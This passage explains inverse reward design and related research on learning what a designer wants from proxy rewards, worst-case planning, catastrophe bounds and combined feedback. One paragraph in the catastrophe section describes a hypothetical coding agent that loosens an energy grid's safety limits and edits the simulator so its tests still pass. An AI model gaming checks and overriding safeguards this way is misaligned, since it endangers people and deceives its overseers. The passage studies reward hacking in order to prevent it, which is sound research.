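| Alice writes | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

This seems closer to how a sensible person would read Alice's reward function. A number she chose to enter is strong evidence of what she wants, while a zero may only mean that she forgot. The certainty in the first row is exaggerated, because the example assumes that designers who think about lava never make mistakes. The 50% is also made up, and the robot would need to know which numbers were defaults. If Alice had copied her reward function from a robot that worked in a foundry, a lava weight of −10 would be weak evidence of her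 own wishes.

So a model should ignore such statements only when nobody chose the numbers, and the original model can't distinguish that case from one where somebody did. Giving the −10 no weight at all seems like the wrong default, particularly because a designer can't easily notice that the robot has disregarded it.

Filan had a related worry about predictability. He compared the text editor Emacs, which shows exactly what he types, with Google's search engine, which guesses what he means. He finds Emacs easier to reason about and thinks predictability is valuable in powerful AI systems. Hadfield-Menell replied that Emacs does a much narrower range of things, and that for complex AI systems "predictable" often means "predictably bad". His reply is a fair defence of not following Alice's zero to the letter, but it is less convincing for her −10, because the literal reading of that number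 was right.

Alice can get the robot to infer that she dislikes lava by putting lava into the training environment. Suppose she adds a third route with 2 steps, one of them on lava. With a lava weight of 0 or +10, the robot would take this shortcut. She writes −2 for grass and −10 for lava, and the robot takes the long route as before. The calculation above now gives a probability of 0.99 that she dislikes lava, because if she didn't, she could have written a weight that made the robot take the shortcut.

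Hadfield-Menell acknowledged in the interview that the model leaves out an important fact, which is that people tend to choose training environments that convey what they care about. A robot that took this into account could learn from the choice of environment as well as from the reward function.

The model assumes that Alice writes her reward function for a robot that will take it literally. If she knows that the robot uses IRD, a different reward function may serve her better, and a robot that expects her to adapt should then interpret what she writes differently. Filan asked how many rounds of this mutual adjustment to assume. Hadfield-Menell answered that it depends on what the designer knows about the environments where the robot will end up.

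### Why the constant is hard to compute

Computing Z(w) takes a few seconds with six proxies and two routes, but it is the main obstacle in a realistic problem. If there are five features and each weight can take ten values, Alice could have written 100,000 proxies. The sum has one term for each proxy, and to compute each term, the robot must solve a planning problem to find out how it would have behaved under that proxy. If the weights can be any real numbers, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies.

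Statisticians call a posterior of this kind *doubly intractable*, because it contains two constants that are hard to compute. The first makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the robot compares two of them, and standard sampling methods use this. The second, Z(w), differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel, and in the worked example it was the only thing that differed.

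### First approximation: sampling proxies

The robot can draw a limited number of proxies at random, plan with each, and add up only the terms for those proxies. The feature values φᵢ that result from proxy i don't depend on the candidate true reward, so the robot can store them and reuse them for every candidate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helps to add one more term, for the case in which the designer writes the candidate w itself. With φ_w for the features of the resulting behaviour, the approximation should be

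Ẑ(w) = exp(β × w·φ_w) + sum over sampled proxies of exp(β × w·φᵢ)

They don't explain why the extra term helps, but the grass example suggests a reason. The exact posterior for "dislikes grass" is 0.88. If the robot samples only one or two proxies, it gets:

| Grass weights of the sampled proxies | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| One 0 and one −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Only a 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
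| Only a −2 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The errors occur when the sample misses the proxies a designer would have liked best. In the last row, the sample has no proxy that leads to the short route, which Alice could have chosen if she didn't mind grass. The extra term guarantees that every candidate is compared with at least one proxy that suits it. With thousands of features and few samples, a random draw would miss the good proxies most of the time, so the extra term probably matters more in large problems.

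The formula printed in the paper has a mistake. Its first term is w·φ_w, without the exponential or the β. This must be a misprint, since the other terms in the sum all have the exponential. In the example, the first term is −6 if Alice dislikes grass and −4 if she doesn't mind it, while all the exponential terms together come to less than 0.03. Both constants are then negative, and so are the "probabilities" obtained by dividing by them. Rescaling them anyway, using one sampled proxy of each kind, gives a probability of 0.40 that she dislikes grass, instead of 0.88. Ratner and colleagues average over sampled proxies, without the extra term, and apply the exponential throughout.

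### Second approximation: treating the proxy as demonstrations

The other approach replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w·φ̃) / sum over trajectories ξ of exp(w·φ(ξ))]^β

The expression in the square brackets comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It gives the probability that someone with true weights w would demonstrate behaviour with features φ̃. Raising it to the power β is the same as observing β such demonstrations. So the robot works out what it would have done in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. β is higher when the robot thinks Alice is better at writing reward functions.

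This avoids planning for every proxy. A standard algorithm can add up the terms for all trajectories without listing them, using roughly as much computation as solving one planning problem for each candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues aren't surprised that the approximation works, since their main point is that a proxy is only a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

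In the example, the expression in brackets is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.881 if Alice dislikes grass and e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.119 if she doesn't. With β = 1 the posterior is 0.88, as before, and the two methods agree for every other β too. Both multiply the odds that she dislikes grass by e²ᵝ, because the same number of proxies lead to each route and the wrong route has a reward 2 units lower than the right one, whether or not she dislikes grass.

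The exact posterior and the demonstration method give different results when the proxies are spread unevenly over the routes. Suppose nine of the ten proxies Alice could write lead to the long route. Her writing one of the nine is then less informative, because she could easily have done so by accident. The exact posterior falls to 0.64. The demonstration method uses only the routes, so it still gives 0.88.

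They also disagree if the training environment contains routes that no proxy would lead to. Suppose there are 50 additional routes that avoid the grass but take 8 steps. No reward function on the list would make the robot choose one, so the exact posterior stays at 0.88. The demonstration method includes them in its sum, as things Alice might have demonstrated:

| Training environment and proxies | Exact posterior | One demonstration |
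|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Nine of ten proxies lead to the long route | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 50 additional routes of 8 steps | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The third row is the more typical case, because almost any map has a huge number of pointless detours. The size of the error depends on how much worse these detours are. If the additional routes took 16 steps instead of 8, they would have almost no effect.

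### Why shifting a feature changes nothing

The constant also stops the robot from drawing conclusions from anything added equally to every route. Suppose a faulty sensor adds one unit of lava to the reading for every route. Both routes in the example then seem to include one lava step, and the long route is worth −16, −6 or +4 depending on the lava weight. If the robot compared only these values, it would conclude that a lava weight of +10 is e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as likely as −10. But the extra unit is no evidence of what Alice wants, since no proxy could have avoided it.

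Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the posterior does not change when the same vector φ₀ is added to the features of every trajectory, so that φ(ξ) becomes φ(ξ) + φ₀.

1. Under any proxy w̃, the reward of every trajectory changes by the same amount, w̃·φ₀. The ranking of the trajectories stays the same, and so does the robot's behaviour. The average features of that behaviour change from φ̃ to φ̃ + φ₀.
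2. The top of the fraction becomes exp(β × w·(φ̃ + φ₀)), which equals exp(β × w·φ₀) × exp(β × w·φ̃).
3. Every term in Z(w) gains the same factor, exp(β × w·φ₀). It doesn't depend on the proxy, so it can be taken outside the sum.
4. The factor appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels.

The proof also works for the second approximation. Each trajectory's term gains a factor of exp(w·φ₀), and raising the whole sum to the power β makes this exp(β × w·φ₀), which cancels as before. The proof works for the corrected version of the sampled constant too, but not for the printed version, because there w·φ₀ is added to the first term while the other terms are multiplied by a factor. This is further evidence that the missing exponential is a misprint.

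The proof requires the shift to be the same for every trajectory as a whole. If the faulty sensor added one unit of lava at every step, the short route would gain 4 units and the long route 6, and a nonzero lava weight could change which route is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving every trajectory the same number of steps. A robot that arrives early would then have to wait at the target until the last step, while the sensor keeps adding lava.

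For the same reason, the robot can never learn the absolute level of the true reward. Adding 100 to the value of every trajectory produces a reward function that fits Alice's proxy equally well. The added constant doesn't affect how a single reward function ranks trajectories, but it matters if the robot looks for the worst case among several reward functions, since one may look worst only because of its constant.

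## Acting when the reward is uncertain

Alice's robot has inferred that she probably dislikes grass, and that lava could have a reward of −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. It has to cross a place she never planned for, and can take either a 3-step route that crosses one cell of lava or a 6-step detour that stays on dirt. Each step still has a reward of −1.

| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
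|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −6 |
| 0 | −3 | −6 |
| +10 | 7 | −6 |
| Average | −3 | −6 |
| Worst case | −13 | −6 |

### The average and the worst case

A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava. Its uncertainty makes no difference here, because planning with the average of several reward functions is the same as planning with one function that has the average weights. The average lava weight is 0, as Alice wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case. In the worst case, crossing the lava scores −13 and the detour scores −6, so the robot takes the detour.

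This cautious detour increases the reward by 7 if the lava weight is −10, but reduces it by 3 if the weight is 0 and by 13 if it is +10. On average over the three possibilities, the detour reduces the reward by 3, so a robot acting on its own probabilities would have no reason to take it.

The probabilities are the weak point, though, because few people would think that unknown glowing terrain is as likely to be very good as disastrous. If the three possible weights were −100, 0 and +10, the average would be −30, and the averaging robot would take the detour too, as it does whenever the average lava weight is below −3. A sensible prior could therefore give much of the protection of worst-case planning, but somebody would have to supply it for terrain that nobody has thought of.

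Averaging is already enough to keep the robot from using the dog basket that looks like a hamper. Depending on how the 20 points are divided between the two sensors, dropping the laundry in the basket is worth 17, −3 or 7, for an average of 7. The bedroom is worth 11 in every case, so a robot that averages goes there.

### The worst case for a whole route or for each step

In practice the robot draws a limited number of reward functions from its posterior and looks for the worst among those. It can do this once for the whole trajectory:

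choose the ξ that maximises: minimum over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)

It can also do it separately at every time step, with φ(s) for the features of a single state:

choose the ξ that maximises: sum over the states s in ξ of (minimum over sampled w of w·φ(s))

Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, and the robot has sampled two reward functions. One gives −10 for lava and 0 for ice, and the other gives the reverse. If we ignore the penalty for taking steps, the worst case for the whole route is −10, since each function penalises only one of the two cells. If the robot takes the worst case separately at each step, the total is −20, because it can use one function for the lava and the other for the ice.

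The step-by-step version is more pessimistic than any single reward function in the sample, but in a preliminary comparison Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it substantially more robust, and using it made more difference than anything else they varied. They suspect this is because the robot has only a sample of its posterior. If lava and ice each independently have a one in three chance of being worth −10, there is a 69% chance that at least one of ten samples penalises both. The step-by-step version needs only one sample that penalises lava and one that penalises ice, which can be different samples, and the chance of that is 97%.

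Taking the worst case separately for each state is also easier to compute, because an ordinary planning algorithm can use the resulting reward for each state. The worst case for a whole trajectory doesn't break down into numbers for individual states, so the robot needs a different method based on linear programming.

### Why caution needs a reference point

Worst-case planning has a flaw that averaging doesn't. Its decisions can depend on where the engineer put the zero on a scale.

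Suppose the robot's software subtracts one from every route's lava count. The short route's count is now 0, and the detour's is −1.

| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −3 | 4 |
| 0 | −3 | −6 |
| +10 | −3 | −16 |
| Worst case | −3 | −16 |

Under each lava weight, the difference between the routes is the same as before, and the averages haven't changed either. But the route through the lava now has the better worst case, so the cautious robot takes it. In general, if an option's features are all zero, it is worth 0 under every reward function, and the robot will pick it unless the alternative is better under all of them.

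Inverse reward design can't settle where the zero belongs, since its posterior is the same after such a shift. The robot has to compare each route with something, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** The robot sets the features of its starting state to zero, so that this state has the same value under every reward function. When it is very uncertain, it tends to stay where it is.
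- **The training features.** The robot subtracts φ̃, the average features of the behaviour that Alice's proxy produced in training. When uncertain, it tries to reproduce those features.
- **The other trajectories.** For each w, the robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all trajectories. This leaves the log probability that a noisy planner with weights w would choose the route.

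In the example, with the original lava counts, the worst cases become:

| Reference point | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state (dirt, no steps taken) | −13 | −6 | Detour |
| Training features (6 steps, no grass or lava) | −7 | 0 | Detour |
| Other trajectories | −7 | −13 | Short route |

In the last row, the method crosses the lava, which is surprising because it is meant to be cautious. It subtracts a number close to the reward of the best route under each w, so the result is close to minus the regret. Crossing the lava could turn out 7 worse than the detour, but the detour could turn out 13 worse than crossing, so the method crosses. The minimax-regret rule that Regan and Boutilier used for bounded rewards would cross for the same reason.

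Using the initial state as the reference has a different drawback. If someone switches the robot on in lava, dirt looks risky by comparison, so the robot may stay in the lava.

The training features did best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to their test maps being similar to their training maps, so that the robot could usually find a route much like one from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, so an engineer has to make it for each new application.

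### The Lavaland experiments

The main experiments, from 2017, took place in a gridworld called Lavaland. The robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot followed the proxy literally, and the others used inverse reward design with worst-case planning. There were four conditions:

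| Condition | What the robot measures | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Lava appears for the first time |
| Disagreeing sensors | Three terrain indicators from each of two sensors | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 measurements, with no indicator for lava | Lava gives unfamiliar measurements |
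| Classifier features | The same 50 measurements, but the proxy uses a classifier's labels | The classifier has to call lava dirt, grass or target |

The software picked the proxy at random in the first two conditions. In the other two, the designer wanted rewards of +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the raw observations, the software fitted a linear function of the 50 measurements to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. For the classifier features, it assigned the three rewards directly to the labels.

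The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava and report the results in bar charts, without exact figures in the text. Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot in the first two conditions. They also avoided lava with raw observations, with results close to those in the simpler conditions. Some of the weightings that fit the training map penalise whatever is unusual about lava, and one such weighting in its sample is enough for the worst-case planner to avoid lava.

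Classifier features were much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier labels each cell separately, so a map with several lava cells has a fair chance of at least one false target. If each lava cell had a 10% chance of being mislabelled as a target, a map with ten of them would have a false target 65% of the time, and the robot would go straight to it. The cautious robots did worse because no linear function of the measurements fully reproduces behaviour that depended on labels.

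The measure doesn't record whether the robot reached the target, how long it took or how much true reward it earned, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. The researchers had used the first two conditions to choose their planning method, so the raw-observation result is probably the more convincing one. No person wrote a reward function in any of the four conditions, and the randomly chosen proxies did not come from the kind of designer that the observation model describes. The experiments therefore test how a robot acts on a broad posterior, but hardly test whether the posterior matches what people want.

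### Larger problems since 2017

Inverse reward design with cautious planning has mostly been tested in gridworlds. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined it with repeated questions to the designer, on grids of 12 by 12 cells. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches, asks about them and updates its posterior, so it can learn about features that were absent from training. Until it has learned enough, it plans cautiously, using either the worst-case reward in each state or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

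The second version lets an engineer adjust the amount of caution. The lava weight has a variance of about 67, so the robot takes the detour if the multiplier on the variance is above 0.045. But variance reflects possible gains as well as possible losses. If the lava weight were either 0 or +10, crossing could do no harm. A worst-case planner would cross, but the variance planner would take the detour if its multiplier were above 0.32.

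Worst-case planning in general has gone further. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained neural-network policies in five environments modelled on real problems. They don't infer the true reward from the environment the proxy was written for. Instead, they assume that it has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that some reference policy encounters, and train a policy that does as well as possible under the worst reward function that fits. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, the guaranteed improvement over that policy is

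r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

χ² measures how differently the new policy distributes its time over states and actions compared with the reference policy. Suppose a policy gains 1 on the proxy and has a χ² of 3. At r = 0.9, it is guaranteed a gain of at least 0.28. At r = 0.8, it could lose up to 0.05, so the reference policy is the safer choice.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*, which penalises departures from the reference policy without considering the worst reward function. This is expected because their method optimises the worst case directly. They also found higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence that the method is useful. The guarantee doesn't extend to places the reference policy never visits, such as lava that nobody has driven through.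 The correlation doesn't limit how bad the reward could be there, so the method treats these places as possibly infinitely bad.

### Avoiding everything new

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise the objection that such a robot will avoid anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Their example is a giant pot of gold that the robot stays away from. Liampas observed what seems to be the same problem in simple cautious planners and called it "blindness to success".

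Most new things in a home are harmless. Suppose a new type of floor has a 5% chance of having a reward of −10 and otherwise has a reward of 0. Crossing it lowers the reward by 0.5 on average but saves 3 steps. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour whenever at least one of its sampled rewards for the floor is −10. The probability of this is 40% with ten samples and over 99% with a hundred. So the robot's caution depends on how many samples its computer can handle, which has nothing to do with what Alice wants.

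However, missing a large gain isn't as bad as destroying something, even if the regret is larger. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that measures such as regret can't distinguish a harmful result from one that is just less good than it could have been. They compare the result with the *baseline value*, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. If leaving the errand undone is worth −8 to Alice, the detour at −6 is an improvement for every lava weight. The short route could leave her 5 worse off than if she had never switched the robot on.

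A result can fall below the baseline without being a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure how harmful a result is, Marklund and colleagues also compare it with the *orthogonal value*. Roughly, this is the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a Minecraft world filled with random blocks where a player had built a city. In their gridworld example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 would undo half of what made the starting point good. On this view, the cautious robot gives up 13 units of reward to avoid harm, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the robot meets something new.

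Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that the robot should use its posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions. If Alice tells the robot the true lava weight, it can take the better route in each case, earning −6, −3 or 7. The average is −0.67, compared with −3 for the averaging robot and −6 for the cautious one. Her answer raises the averaging robot's average reward by 2.3 and the cautious robot's by 5.3, and the robot needs to be cautious only until she gives it.

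Asking a person is a good option when someone is available and the robot can wait. A car on a motorway can't stop to ask about an object in its lane, and a robot in an unfamiliar building might have a hundred questions. A robot with no feature for lava would also have trouble describing it in a question, although it could show a picture. The robots in the 2017 experiments did not ask questions, and how well asking works depends heavily on which questions the robot chooses.

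### The 2026 catastrophe result

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, considers agents capable of far more damage than the ruined robot described above. It examines how much information a proxy reward must contain before such an agent can safely optimise it. "Consequentialist" here means that the reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

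In their model, the designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information about the true reward that the proxy needs if the result is to stay above a safety threshold:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D(threshold ‖ chance level)

Chance level is roughly the true reward that results from optimising a reward function unrelated to what people want. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how hard it is to do better than chance by the required amount. Each outcome has an average probability, over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages.

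A simplified version shows where the two factors come from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are good, and the designer wants a good outcome at least half the time. The outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, and nobody knows in advance which. The agent will pick the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest, so the top-ranked outcome has to be good in about half of the groups. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information for each group. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the total is at least 2.3 million bits.

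In this model, the danger comes from a competent agent with the wrong objective. An agent that does nothing useful is safe. A humanoid robot with a random, untrained neural network, for example, would probably just fall over. But a coding agent that manages an energy grid's software could do harm if it is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger them, then modify the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could patch this loophole but couldn't list all the others in advance.

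How alarming the theorem is depends on how many bits are needed. A small image file could hold 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real coding agent would need vastly more, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the bound depends on the information needed to pick out *a safe* outcome, which can be much less than a full description of one. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

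The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the reward of any other. A second version relaxes this by sorting outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward but the rewards of different cells are still independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that this doesn't help much, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. Attaining some outcome in a large cell, such as "the laundry arrives and nothing breaks", is much easier than attaining any particular one, so the bound can become small.

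Alice's problem is at the other extreme, with only six possible true rewards. She could convey hers completely in 2.6 bits, and what she conveys about grass applies to every map. The theorem doesn't cover this case. How much to worry about powerful agents depends largely on whether human preferences are more like a few weights that apply everywhere or a million unrelated groups.

### Whether an uncertain agent escapes

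The catastrophe paper's proofs cover an agent that averages over possible rewards, though the paper doesn't discuss inverse reward design. Marklund and colleagues show that an agent with a correct posterior does at least as well using the average true reward given the proxy as it does using the proxy itself. But this average is calculated from the proxy, so it can't contain more information about what the designer wants than the proxy does, and the same bound applies.

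The theorem can still apply when the robot plans for the worst case. If the robot gives each state its lowest possible reward, the result is another fixed reward function, and the theorem applies to that too.

The robot could compare every plan with doing nothing in its actual environment, and act only if the plan is at least as good under every reward function it considers. Its objective would then depend on the environment, a case the theorem doesn't cover. If the true reward is among those it considers, the robot can't leave the designer worse off in expectation than if it had done nothing. This is a safeguard for Alice, with her six possible rewards. But if preferences are as complicated as the theorem assumes, a sample of reward functions will almost certainly not include the true one, and including enough of them to be safe could rule out every plan except doing nothing.

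Limiting the agent's capability is another option. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can produce better results than an uninformed policy, if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to such policies. The proof only establishes that a suitable proxy and penalty strength exist. It uses a proxy made of the true reward plus random noise, so it doesn't cover a designer with systematic blind spots. The improvement may also be tiny. Liu and colleagues' method similarly penalizes moving away from a reference policy.

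The theorem also requires the objective to be fixed in advance. An agent that keeps asking questions while it works doesn't meet this condition. Marklund and colleagues suggest that such questions, along with feedback on the agent's actions, might reduce the risk without making the agent less capable, but they don't prove how many questions would be enough.

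## Combining several written rewards with each other and with other evidence

A designer can give the robot more evidence at the start, rather than waiting for its questions, by writing several reward functions. Engineers usually look for one function that works in every training environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, and the software works out a common one. They call this *independent* reward design and the usual process *joint* reward design.

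### One reward function per environment

The software applies the observation model of inverse reward design (IRD) to each proxy. It assumes that the designer writes each proxy without regard to the others, so their probabilities multiply:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ)

Suppose Alice's robot may have to cross grass and gravel. Each step adds −1, and the weights for grass and gravel are each either 0 or −2, which gives four equally likely true rewards. In the first environment, the robot can take 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, or go round in 6. The second environment is the same, with gravel in place of grass. Alice dislikes both, but in each environment she sets only the weight that matters there. She writes −2 for grass and 0 for gravel in the first, and the reverse in the second. The robot goes round both times. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

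| True weights | After the first proxy | After both proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Grass −2, gravel −2 | 0.440 | 0.776 |
| Grass −2, gravel 0 | 0.440 | 0.105 |
| Grass 0, gravel −2 | 0.060 | 0.105 |
| Grass 0, gravel 0 | 0.060 | 0.014 |

The first proxy shows how Alice weighs grass against steps, and the second shows how she weighs gravel against steps. Neither zero is evidence that she doesn't mind that terrain, because the zero had no effect in the environment she wrote it for.

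In a third place, a shortcut saves 3 steps but crosses one cell of grass and one of gravel. Alice wouldn't want the robot to take it, because she would lose 4 to save 3. The average weights in the posterior are −1.76 each, so the robot expects to lose 3.52 and goes around. It would take the shortcut if it followed either proxy literally, or if the software averaged the numbers Alice wrote, which would make both weights −1.

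As in IRD, the software estimates the normalising constant for each environment from a random sample of proxies. It then samples possible true rewards with the *Metropolis algorithm*, which starts from one candidate and repeatedly proposes a change to it. If the new candidate is more probable, the algorithm accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new candidate's probability divided by the current one's. For example, it would accept a move from the first row of the table to the second 0.105 / 0.776 = 14% of the time. In the long run, it visits each candidate in proportion to its probability.

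The robot plans with the average of the sampled weights, which ignores the remaining uncertainty. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they aimed to make reward design easier rather than to make the robot cautious.

### How people did with the two methods

In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for five grid maps, both separately and jointly. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated arm with seven joints, one each for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. The researchers measured regret in environments the participants had not seen, including 100 random maps in the grid study.

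Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret than joint design. People also found it easier, with an average rating of 5.49 against 2.35 for joint design in the grid study. Everyone in that study used independent design first, so practice should have favoured joint design.

The independent method had another advantage because it used inference, while the robot received the joint reward unchanged. Ratner and colleagues therefore also applied IRD to the joint reward, treating it as if the designer had chosen the same proxy in every environment. This lowered the joint reward's regret, but independent design still did significantly better in both studies.

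Independent design probably had an advantage because people got the behaviour right more often when they worked on one environment at a time. In the formulas, only the robot's behaviour in training affects the inference, so the posterior would have been the same if Alice had written −2 for both terrains in a single reward function. Independent design therefore doesn't provide more information when people succeed at both tasks.

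Three further grid studies, with 80 people each, tested when the method helps. On average, independent design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret, but the advantage depended on the maps:

- **Features per map.** Independent design did better when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, each map was about as hard as the joint problem. In both cases the methods performed about the same.
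- **Number of maps.** Regret was lower with independent design for sets of three to nine maps, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five.
- **Difficulty of each map.** People worked faster on maps where many reward functions produced the right route. Maps where few did were more informative, and regret was lower after people had worked on them. The advantage of independent design in regret was clear on the easy maps, but not statistically significant on the hard ones.

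The second and third results imply a trade-off in choosing training environments. An easy map saves the designer time, but her success on it reveals less about what she wants.

The main limitation is that the researchers showed participants the trajectory they had to produce. This let the researchers measure regret exactly, but participants never had to decide what they wanted. All the target trajectories also came from one hidden reward function, so a single set of weights was guaranteed to explain them. A real designer might want different things in different rooms for reasons the features don't capture. She might also forget about vases in every room, and the software would count five instances of the same oversight as independent evidence.

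### One formula for many kinds of evidence

A person who writes a reward function may later push the robot aside or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues proposed *reward-rational choice* as a way to use all of this evidence together. It treats everything the person does as a choice, and a system needs two things to interpret it. The *choice set* C contains what she could have done. The *grounding function* ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, which the reward function can score. The usual exponential formula then gives the probability of her choice c:

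P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

where the options in C determine the normalising constant.

| What the person does | Choice set | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | That route |
| Pushes the robot | Every possible push | The robot's planned route, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Switches it off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The route so far, followed by standing still |
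| Writes a proxy reward | Every proxy she could have written | What the robot does with that proxy in the training environment |

Inverse reward design is therefore a special case, with proxies as the choice set and training behaviour as the grounding. Pressing the off switch also expresses a preference, though less obviously. If Alice does nothing, the robot completes its planned route, so pressing the switch shows that she prefers an unfinished trip to that route.

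Suppose the robot is on the 3-step route over lava, and she switches it off after one step. Reaching the target earns a reward of 5, standing still earns 0, and β = 1. As before, the three lava weights start equally likely.

| Lava weight | Reward if it continues | Reward if switched off | Probability that she switches it off | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | −1 | 0.999 | 0.955 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
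| +10 | 12 | −1 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |

This one press gives the robot evidence about lava, which her proxy could not provide because the training environment had none. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the true reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each. It ends up fairly sure about both grass and lava.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this. If each of two sources resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. The paper adds that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so evidence from several environments may be more useful than several kinds of evidence from one. For example, Alice's use of the off switch was informative because it happened in a new place.

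Jeon and colleagues illustrate combining a proxy reward with other feedback, using a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A proxy that worked in two training environments left many candidates that failed in two test environments. After the designer improved one of the robot's trajectories and answered one comparison, all the remaining candidates produced the right behaviour in all four environments. The researchers generated this feedback from a known true reward and treated it as free of errors, so the example shows how the method works but not how well it would work with real people.

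#### What the choice of feedback reveals

Multiplying the probabilities makes sense if the robot decides which kind of feedback to request, but if the person decides, it ignores what their choice reveals. Suppose Alice could also have pushed the robot onto another route. If she switched it off instead, she may have thought that no available push would keep it out of the lava.

Jeon and colleagues model a person giving feedback as making two choices. She first chooses the kind of feedback, then the feedback itself. In simulations with lava, a robot that took both choices into account learned more than one that considered only the feedback it received. For example, when the simulated person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, the robot also learned that reaching the goal was important. But if people chose the kind of feedback at random, learning from that choice increased regret.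 Someone may press the off switch because it is the only control she remembers, so a robot should probably learn from the choice of kind only after checking that people make it with some care.

#### Where the formula is awkward

Researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to choose informative feedback across several environments. But *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that the framework often can't be applied directly, because the choice set for feedback such as a demonstration may be infinite. The sampling methods for IRD deal with the same problem.

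Some feedback also has no useful grounding. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists the grounding of a rating as the trajectory that the person rated, whatever rating she gave. Under the formula above, all ratings of a trajectory would then be equally probable, so the robot would learn nothing from them. A system that uses ratings needs another rule to connect the number to the reward.

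### When the sources disagree

Multiplication works well when the observation models are roughly right. When one of them is wrong, it can produce a confident answer that neither source supports. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice saying she wants avocado toast but nearly always choosing cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may choose cake in moments of weakness. Suppose the software considers three possible favourites:

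| | Toast | Cake | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability based on what she says | 0.9799 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Probability based on what she does | 0.0001 | 0.9799 | 0.02 |
| Both, multiplied and rescaled | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

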